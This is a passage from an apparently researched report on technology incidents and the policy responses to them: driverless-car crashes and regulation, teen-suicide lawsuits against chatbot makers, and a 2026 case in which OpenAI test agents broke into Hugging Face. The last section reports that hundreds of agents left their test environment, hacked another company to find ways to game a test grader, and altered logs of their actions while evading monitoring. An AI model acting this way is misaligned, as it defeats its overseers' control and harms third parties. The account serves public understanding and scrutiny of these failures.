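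The car detected Herzberg about six seconds before it hit her, when it was some 350 feet away and travelling at roughly 40 miles an hour. It could have stopped in under 100 feet. But the software could not determine whether she was a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian, so it failed to predict her path. It was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. Only 1.2 seconds before impact did the software recognise a bicycle moving into the car's lane. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's computer was driving, and the system was not designed to alert the operator, as Connecticut Public (2018) reported.

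The operator told investigators that she had been watching the system's display and had not used her phones until after the crash, but police concluded that she had been streaming a television talent show. In the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), federal investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash. The investigators also criticised Arizona for weak oversight of testing.

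Prosecutors charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. The footage of her was the most memorable part of the coverage, and it drew attention to her rather than to the company that had relied on her as its only safeguard.

Uber's test cars had driven only a few million miles, and the United States has about one road death for every 90 million miles driven. A death after so few miles was a bad sign, although a single event cannot establish a rate.

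### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a San Francisco street, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, as it was programmed to do after minor crashes, and dragged her about 20 feet. She was seriously hurt.

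Cruise staff planned to show regulators a video of the whole event, but poor connections sometimes kept it from playing properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had dragged the woman. They preferred to let the "video speak for itself", according to Fortune (2024), and gave journalists a shorter version because they were intent on blaming the Nissan's driver. Early news reports therefore left out the dragging, much as the first reports on the Titanic repeated White Star's assurances.

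California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Cruise soon halted its service everywhere, and its chief executive resigned. Cruise and GM hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, which produced a 195-page report in January 2024. The firm found no proof that Cruise had intended to mislead anyone, as ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* noted, but it criticised Cruise for continuing to share incomplete facts after it knew more. The law professor Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included GM, and that its report described Cruise's internal discussions at length but omitted GM's.

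| Consequence | Reason |
|---|---|
| DMV suspends permits, October 2023 | Both: unsafe cars, and misrepresenting safety information |
| Recall of 950 cars, November 2023 | The crash: new software to stop cars pulling over after such a collision |
| Fine of $112,500, California utilities regulator, 2024 | Withholding information |
| Fine of $1.5 million, NHTSA, 2024 | Crash reports that left out the dragging |
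| Fine of $500,000, Justice Department, 2024 | A false report to NHTSA |

All the fines were for what Cruise told officials or failed to tell them. Cruise fixed its software within weeks of the crash, so the suspension would probably have been much shorter if the company had been candid. The fines were trivial for a business on which GM had spent about $10 billion. Losing the permit mattered far more, because Cruise could not earn money or regain trust while its cars were idle. GM stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding.

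### Waymo's year of incidents

On 27 October 2025 a Waymo ran over and killed KitKat, a cat that lived in a corner shop in San Francisco's Mission District. The company said the cat had darted under the car as it pulled away. News outlets around the world covered the story, and Jackie Fielder, who represented the district on the city's Board of Supervisors, proposed a resolution asking the state to let each county's voters decide whether to allow driverless cars. A spokeswoman for the city's animal control agency estimated that cars kill hundreds of animals there every year, so the coverage was sensational even where it was accurate. The death did raise a fair technical question about whether a stationary Waymo can detect something small beneath it, but a county vote would not have answered it.

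The school-bus violations received less attention at first but were potentially much more serious. Drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases in which Waymos failed to stop, including one in which the car paused and then drove on while a pupil was in the road. Atlanta's schools recorded six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's schools asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads when pupils were travelling, but the company refused.

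NHTSA began investigating in October 2025, and in December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars, listing no collisions in its filing. For a driverless fleet a recall usually means a software update, and Waymo had already finished installing this one by 17 November. The update apparently did not work, since most of the incidents NHTSA knows about happened after it was installed. On 6 November 2026 the agency opened a review of the remedy. Publicity may have encouraged schools to report more incidents, as it did Toyota owners, but it cannot explain why cars with the new software passed buses at all.

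In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. Waymo said that its car had braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6, and that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations. Waymo disclosed the crash promptly and kept its permits.

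That spring some Waymos drove into flooded streets. The company recalled its cars, and in May it suspended service in Atlanta and three Texas cities during extreme weather. The next day it stopped using freeways because of trouble with construction zones, SFist (2026) reported. Its cars had driven past ramp closure signs and into active work areas 13 times in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo then issued its sixth recall, which covered about 4,000 cars, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*.

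Waymo returned to the freeways later in the year. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to overtake highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, until an officer swerved in front of it. A video of the encounter spread widely. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The company then stopped freeway rides in every state, although the order covered only California.

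Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the department acted because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered work zones after earlier fixes failed, though the video may have hurried the decision. Waymo replied that the incident on Highway 101 involved no injuries or collisions. Most near misses don't, and a few harmless entries are little evidence of what will happen when a car meets a road crew at freeway speed. The restriction also matched the fault, since it did not affect Waymo's service on ordinary streets.

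### Miles, crashes and human drivers

Waymo publishes a comparison of its crash rate with that of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company identifies its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and counts every crash in which someone was hurt or an airbag deployed, regardless of fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage estimates from the same counties, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. About 32 percent of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, so it raises the human injury rate to account for them.

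| Crashes involving | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Expected from humans over Waymo's mileage | Waymo's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | about 58 | about 3 |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | about 1,020 | about 180 |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | about 440 | about 80 |

Waymo had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and 82 percent fewer with any injury. The difference was largest at junctions, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes compared with 404 expected for human drivers, and smallest in rear-end collisions, where it had 88 compared with 169. Without an allowance for unreported crashes, Waymo would still have had about 74 percent fewer injury crashes.

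The percentages for individual cities are less reliable. Waymo's injury rate varies little, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while its estimate for human drivers ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. San Francisco has the largest reduction of the five cities, 90 percent, mainly because the human estimate there is so high, and that estimate depends on how the company weights neighbourhoods.

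Researchers without a stake in Waymo have found a smaller but still large safety advantage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate 68 percent below that of human drivers and its injury crash rate 81 percent below. The reduction in San Francisco was only 35 percent, and in Austin the rate was 4 percent higher, though on little data. Choosing which crashes to count took judgement, but the researchers also thought that companies report eligible crashes more fully than people do, which would make Waymo look worse than it is.

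Critics object less to the calculations than to the use of the average human driver as the standard. That average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, and Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that beating it is better than nothing but still an unacceptable goal. Waymo says it cannot compare itself with sober drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. It can answer the related objection that its cars are newer than most. In a study it did with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims than recent models with human drivers. Quartz (2026) reported other limits, including that the cars use only roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

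The data cannot yet show whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, or whether they are safer on freeways. At the national death rate, human drivers would be expected to have about three fatal crashes over 271 million miles, which is too few for a firm comparison, and Waymo publishes no separate figure for deaths. Waymo also leaves freeways out of its data because it has driven too little on them. California's ban therefore covers the roads on which Waymo has published no evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers.

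Crash rates don't include cases where a car passes a school bus's extended stop arm or enters a closed lane without hitting anything. Waymo can therefore have an excellent injury record and still have software that mishandles school buses, just as the Pinto had an ordinary death rate and a dangerous fuel tank. Regulators can get the software fixed without denying the injury record.

### The federal crash-reporting order

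Waymo's comparison and the largest fine against Cruise both rely on Standing General Order 2021-01, which NHTSA issued in June 2021. The order introduced mandatory incident reporting, a legal duty on a company to tell an authority about defined incidents within a set time. It covers fully driverless systems and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human supervises. A company must report certain crashes if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact.

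At first, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and reported others monthly. In 2023, NHTSA added a five-day deadline for some crashes of driverless systems. In April 2025, as part of a plan to loosen rules for the industry, it extended the one-day deadline to five days. It also ended the requirement to file a report every month, and a company no longer has to report a crash that another company has already reported, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). The amendment also dropped many trivial scrapes, so a fall in reports after it took effect that June would not show that the cars had improved.

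NHTSA designed the order to find defects, and its totals are a poor way to rank companies. In the 2021–2024 reports, the IIHS researchers found 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, after removing duplicates and events that were not real crashes. They judged only 22 percent serious enough to report to the police. Waymo had 89 of these, Cruise 50, Amazon's Zoox 10, and all others together 10. Waymo had the most crashes, but it also drove a great deal and may well have had the lowest rate. Companies do not have to report their mileage, and only Waymo volunteers it, so Zoox's low count could reflect a very safe car or very little driving.

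Level 2 crash figures are even harder to compare. Some manufacturers receive crash data from their cars automatically, while others learn of a crash only if a customer complains, so the companies with the best data can look the most dangerous. Similar reporting bias misled people about Toyota. NHTSA has also acknowledged that companies sometimes reported driver-assistance systems as driverless ones, and vice versa.

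*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types in the federal reports with the mix among human drivers. This method covers every company but does not measure how often any of them crashes. Counts based on news stories also need mileage to produce a rate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 driverless-car incidents per million miles from a public database of AI incidents, but it divides incidents from several places by mileage from California alone. Its counts rose slightly over time while the rate per mile fell, but neither trend was statistically significant.

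### The rules in late 2026

The crash-reporting order was due to expire in April 2026. NHTSA had said in 2025 that it would propose making the requirement permanent, and in May 2026 it asked for approval to reinstate the data collection for three more years. The IIHS supported keeping the system, which it called the only national crash-reporting requirement for automated vehicles, but wanted better data before fleets grow much larger. Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, also supported continued mandatory reporting.

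Federal regulators do not license driverless cars before they go on the road. NHTSA sets vehicle standards, investigates defects and can force a recall. It can also exempt a limited number of cars from standards written for human drivers, such as those that assume a steering wheel. The 2025 plan opened NHTSA's exemption programme to vehicles built in the United States.

States decide whether and where the cars may operate, and their approaches differ. California requires one permit from the DMV to drive and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. In August 2026 the commission allowed Waymo to expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego, as Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*. Since July 2026, a law passed in 2024 has let the state's police send the manufacturer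 a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, because there is no driver to ticket. Texas, which long let companies operate without a permit, began requiring state authorisation in 2026.

The freeway restriction has no end date, and before it can be lifted Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. On 21 November, Sinkewicz reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* that the company had filed two more recalls, one over how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and the other over how they respond to people directing traffic by hand.

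## Chatbots and young people's suicides, 2024–2026

Since October 2024, American families have sued the companies behind Character.AI, ChatGPT and Gemini over teenagers who died by suicide or came close to it. The first suits drew heavy coverage, and within about a year lawmakers and companies had changed the rules for young users. Suicide usually has several causes, so nobody can reconstruct a chatbot's role in one the way investigators reconstructed the Uber crash in Tempe. By early December 2026, no jury appeared to have decided whether a chatbot caused any of the deaths.

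Coverage of suicide can do harm. In a 2020 *BMJ* paper, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled 31 studies and found that suicides rose by about 13 percent after news of a celebrity's suicide, though general reporting had no clear effect. The World Health Organization asks journalists to leave out methods and to say where people can find help. People in crisis can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, or call the Samaritans on 116 123 in Britain and Ireland.

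### Two families in court

Character.AI lets people chat with bots that play celebrities, fictional characters or characters that users invent. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversations with a bot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had recently rehired the founders and licensed the company's technology. In her written Senate testimony (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025), she alleged that chatbots had manipulated and sexually groomed her son, that one had posed as a licensed psychotherapist, and that the platform had no way to alert an adult when he mentioned suicide.

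Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on 26 August. They alleged that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology on conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI denied responsibility. It later told the court that ChatGPT had urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

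| Case | Established | Alleged but never tested at trial |
|---|---|---|
| Setzer | He had sexualised conversations with the chatbot. The companies settled without admitting liability. | The chatbots groomed him and caused his death. |
| Raine | He discussed suicide with ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. | ChatGPT encouraged him, and OpenAI's design choices caused his death. |

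OpenAI made that acknowledgement in a blog post on the day the Raines sued. It is the strongest evidence of a general defect because it came from the company and applied to every user.

A ruling in Garcia's case was narrower than some coverage implied. Character.AI's lawyers had argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the suit. *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that Judge Anne Conway refused on 21 May 2025 to dismiss the claims on that ground. When deciding whether to dismiss a suit, an American judge assumes that the plaintiff's alleged facts are true and asks only whether the law would offer a remedy. According to an Associated Press report on the Free Speech Center's site, Conway was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", but she let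 the company invoke its users' right to receive that output.

Free-speech advocates objected to the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by a civil liberties group, calls the judge's analysis cursory and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from a conservative think tank, also criticises the ruling. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* notes the ruling's tentative wording, "at this stage". If courts treated chatbot output as protected speech, states would find it harder to defend laws limiting what chatbots may say. The parties settled before an appeals court could decide whether it is protected.

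### Three months of new rules

Most of the official and corporate responses came within about nine weeks of the Raines' suit.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 September | OpenAI promises parental controls, which it launches on 29 September |
| 11 September | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, orders seven companies to explain how their chatbots affect children |
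| 16 September | Garcia and Adam Raine's father testify before a Senate subcommittee |
| 13 October | California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signs SB 243 |
| 29 October | Character.AI announces that it will end open-ended chat for users under 18 |

OpenAI's controls let a parent set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off some features and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. The teenager has to agree to link the accounts and can unlink them, although the parent then gets a notice. The controls are therefore least likely to help a teenager who is hiding something.

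SB 243 covers "companion" chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations that meet a user's social needs. An operator must publish and follow a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that the chatbot is an AI, suggest a break at least every three hours and take steps to prevent sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

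The bill predated the Raine case, as Kefauver's drug bill predated the thalidomide story. State senator Steve Padilla introduced it in January 2025, and Garcia campaigned for it. Unlike Kefauver's bill, it addressed the harm that reporters were covering, though imperfectly. If OpenAI's account is right, ChatGPT had already referred Adam Raine to help many times, so a duty to make referrals would not have protected him. A duty to stop harmful content comes closer to addressing what his parents say went wrong.

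On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the bots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. Newsom thought the bill might amount to a total ban on minors using such products. Two weeks later, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, a federal bill to keep AI companions from minors.

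Character.AI imposed much the same restriction on itself the next day, citing questions that news reports and regulators had raised about what teenagers might encounter on the service. It phased out open-ended chat for younger users by 25 November and let them make stories and videos instead. Lawyers for the families suing the company worried about the effect of suddenly cutting off teenagers who had become emotionally dependent on the chatbots (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*).

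### Settlements, new suits and a bankruptcy

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle five cases, including Garcia's, on undisclosed terms. The court dismissed her case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

The suits against OpenAI multiplied. In February a San Francisco judge grouped 12 of them and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's coordination order (2026) includes the Raine case. Some plaintiffs say that ChatGPT endorsed suicidal thoughts, and others that it reinforced delusions, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against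 OpenAI* (2026). In October Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents several plaintiffs, announced a suit over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, who it says had no history of mental health problems.

States have taken a different legal route. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, and a federal judge later returned the case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 14 October eight more states sued, including Arizona and West Virginia. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. A state can win a deception case by proving that the company misled customers, without proving that ChatGPT caused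 a particular death. Toyota and Cruise also faced penalties for what they had told people.

The parents of a 13-year-old in North Carolina are suing Google, alleging that its chatbot Gemini, on a school laptop, drew her into an obsession and encouraged plans for suicide, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Besides facing lawsuits, the company had struggled to earn revenue, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Its founders had left in 2024, and it was competing with much larger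 companies, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). The ban on open-ended chat probably cost it little directly, because under a tenth of its users had said they were under 18.

Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions on user data for the sale, but the company's draft contract included none of them, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). On 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named a buyer that had bid more than $32 million and would keep the service running. It said that chat histories would move with the platform, but that accounts and data of users under 18 would not. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and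 8 December.

### How often people in crisis turn to chatbots

OpenAI published the largest count in October 2025. It estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure. The count covers users of all ages and does not show what caused their distress.

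Surveys give a better idea of young people's habits. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, found in 2025 that 72 percent of teenagers had tried AI companions. McBain and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 for a study in *JAMA Network Open*. About 13 percent, or an estimated 5.4 million people nationwide, had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. Of the respondents who had done so, 93 percent called the advice helpful. But people may like bad advice, and the survey did not check whether they felt better later.

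The same lead researcher also tested how chatbots respond to questions about suicide. His team wrote 30 questions, had 13 clinicians rate how dangerous a direct answer to each would be, and put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered the most dangerous questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest. For questions of intermediate risk, the chatbots did not reliably distinguish riskier questions from safer ones. The test used single questions, so it could not detect the failure in long conversations that OpenAI had admitted.

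OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated model gave the response the company wanted in 91 percent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version. OpenAI chose the conversations and defined a good response, so the test is better evidence of improvement than of safety. Companies have since replaced the models in both tests.

### Does use raise or lower the risk?

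Even a long list of deaths that followed chatbot conversations cannot show whether chatbots increase suicides. The WHO counts more than 720,000 suicides a year, or about 9 for every 100,000 people. At that rate, there would be about 72,000 suicides a year among ChatGPT's 800 million users even if it had no effect. The real number depends on users' ages and countries, but many people who die by suicide will have used a chatbot recently, just as many will have used a search engine.

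Perlis and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 20,000 American adults and found that daily users of generative AI had about 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression. Chatbots could have made them depressed, or depressed people could have used chatbots more, so comparing users with non-users is not enough to show that chatbots cause harm.

Randomised trials avoid this problem, but the main ones have studied adults and other outcomes. Fang and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to different kinds of ChatGPT conversation for four weeks. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but the trial did not randomise how much people used it. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders. Users' symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list, but researchers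 monitored the messages so they could step in, which ordinary chatbot companies do not do.

Maples and colleagues (2024) offer the clearest suggestion that chatbots prevent suicides. They surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group and could not include anyone who had died. None of these studies estimates how chatbots affect suicide attempts or deaths among young people, and no such causal estimate appears to exist.

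The lawsuits can still reveal a defect. A transcript may show that a chatbot responded dangerously to a child in crisis, just as a recording may show why one car crashed. The company can fix that fault without knowing its effect on the national suicide rate.

### The antidepressant warnings

Regulators had much better evidence when they faced a similar problem with antidepressants. In 2003 the FDA began to warn that the drugs might increase suicidal thoughts in young people, and in October 2004 it ordered a black-box warning, its strongest, for their labels. Hammad, Laughren and Racoosin (2006), of the FDA, combined 24 trials with about 4,600 children and teenagers. About 4 percent of those on antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2 percent on a placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide.

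The drugs also worked for some patients. Bridge and colleagues (2007) estimated that doctors had to treat about 10 depressed young people for one more to improve, and about 112 for one more to have suicidal thoughts or make an attempt. The FDA wanted doctors to watch patients more closely but did not tell them to stop prescribing.

Many doctors and families avoided the drugs anyway. *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage* (Lu and colleagues, 2014) used records from 11 American health plans to compare each age group with its own earlier trend. In the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was 31 percent below trend among adolescents and 24 percent below among young adults. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, used as a stand-in for suicide attempts, were 22 percent above trend among adolescents, or about 2 more per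 100,000. Deaths by suicide did not change detectably.

Catherine Barber and two Harvard colleagues replied in the *BMJ* that poisonings with psychiatric drugs are a poor measure of suicide attempts, because some are accidents and most attempts by overdose involve other medicines. In the government's national survey of high-school students, the share who reported a suicide attempt fell from 8.5 percent in 2003 to 6.9 percent in 2007.

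Studies of deaths conflict as well. Gibbons and colleagues (2007) linked the warnings to a 14 percent rise in youth suicide in the United States between 2003 and 2004. Critics noted that American prescribing had barely fallen by then, and that suicides went down when it dropped sharply in 2005. In a 2024 review in *Health Affairs*, Soumerai and colleagues concluded from the studies with the strongest designs that the warnings had reduced treatment and were followed by more poisonings and suicide deaths. Soumerai also co-wrote the disputed 2014 study. The evidence that treatment fell is much stronger than the evidence on how this affected suicide attempts.

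### Acting early

Supporters of early rules can point to the 737 MAX, which kept flying while officials waited for a fix they knew it needed. A trial that could detect an effect on suicide would need a very large number of young people, and the companies would have replaced the chatbot by the time it ended. Meanwhile, a faulty safeguard reaches everyone who uses the same model. Crisis procedures, truthful labels and limits on sexual content cost little, and companies can reverse them if they work badly. These arguments support most of SB 243.

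The case for a ban is weaker, and this is where the antidepressant precedent matters most. Taking chatbots away from millions of young people could create new risks if some had been getting comfort or useful advice and found nothing to replace it. Others might move to apps with fewer safeguards. Age checks also require companies to collect more information about everyone, including adults. And unlike the FDA, lawmakers have no trials showing that the product raises the risk. Supporters of a ban can reply that nobody has proved a benefit either, and that a company selling companionship to children should have to prove that it is safe.

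Better data could narrow this disagreement, but the figures California will collect are of limited use, because a rise in crisis referrals could mean that more users are in distress, that more people use the service or that the software has become better at detecting distress. Companies could learn more by introducing a safeguard to randomly chosen groups at different times and comparing their outcomes. Character.AI instead withdrew open-ended chat from all its under-18 users within the same few weeks, which left no similar group on the platform for comparison.

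## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. AI agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on computers with little human direction. The incident injured nobody, and the known damage was small. Accidents that change policy have usually killed someone, but within three months this one led to a Senate investigation, two bills and a White House demand that AI companies report such events immediately.

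Computers logged much of what the agents did in this case, whereas the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide depend on private conversations whose effect nobody can measure. But most of the logs belonged to OpenAI, and the news changed each time the company released more of them.

### July: a "rogue" agent

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system" that had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he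 strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent".

The next day's headlines called the agent "rogue". The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle published *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), and Scientific American published *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026). Both headlines attribute the word to OpenAI, but the statement Fatimah quoted from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the event "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". Cameron also wrote that the agent "ran amok". By early August, The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) described OpenAI's technology as having "a mind of its own".

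Reporters had little other information. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident at a press event on 23 July, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Four days later, Wilkins (2026) wrote in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* that holes were forming in the company's story. Delangue wanted OpenAI to release the details and provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). When Hugging Face published a 23-page analysis, a reporter for Fortune (2026) compared the printout to a "sci-fi novel".

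### August: 700 agents

On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, published a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had requested. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarised both. About 1,200 agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. Earlier accounts had suggested "one or two", according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. The July headlines sounded sensational but understated the number of agents several hundredfold.

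Some coverage also got the purpose of the attack partly wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* described the goal as stealing the answers to a test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers. The agents were mainly looking for information about the program that graded the test, so that they could get it to accept answers they had not reached honestly. They also altered records of their own actions.

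OpenAI's monitoring had failed badly. On 17 July the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. It did not find evidence that its own agents were the intruders until 20 July, about a week after the attack peaked.

OpenAI limited the outside investigators' review to the events of 7 to 13 July, although the activity that led to the attack had begun in May. OpenAI's own report left out the instructions its staff had given the agents.

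Three days after the reports came out, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a summary in plain English. He described three successive "secret AI civilizations" inside OpenAI, the last of which took over part of the company. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) recounts the argument that followed. Anil Seth, who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, called Patel's account "dangerously misleading" because it used human terms for technical systems. Seth agreed, however, that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that companies needed far better methods of testing and containment.

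### September: extinction

The discussion then shifted from the break-in to human extinction. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and said that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Franzen (2026) recounts these events in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* but disagrees with the alarm, and worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

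Wright (2026) reported on 15 September, in *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns*, that a "chorus of alarm" was growing and that another researcher had left Google DeepMind with a similar warning. ABC News' wire story *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) covered the revived debate, and CBS News took it up on national television later that month in *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* (2026).

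Hubinger's figure reached Congress within two days. On 10 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face incident. His letter, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) obtained, cited three Anthropic researchers as saying the risk was above 10 percent. The figure was a personal judgement, and nobody could check it against a rival calculation, as people could with the estimates for Alar.

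The spread of the figure partly fits Kuran and Sunstein's informational cascade, since most people who repeated it could not assess it and relied on the reputation of those who gave it. But researchers at these companies see models that the public does not, so their opinions are more informative than one school's decision to copy another's ban on apples. The incident is weak evidence about extinction but much better evidence that a leading company can lose track of what its agents are doing. The same lapse could be far more serious if the target were a bank or a hospital.

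### The dispute over "rogue"

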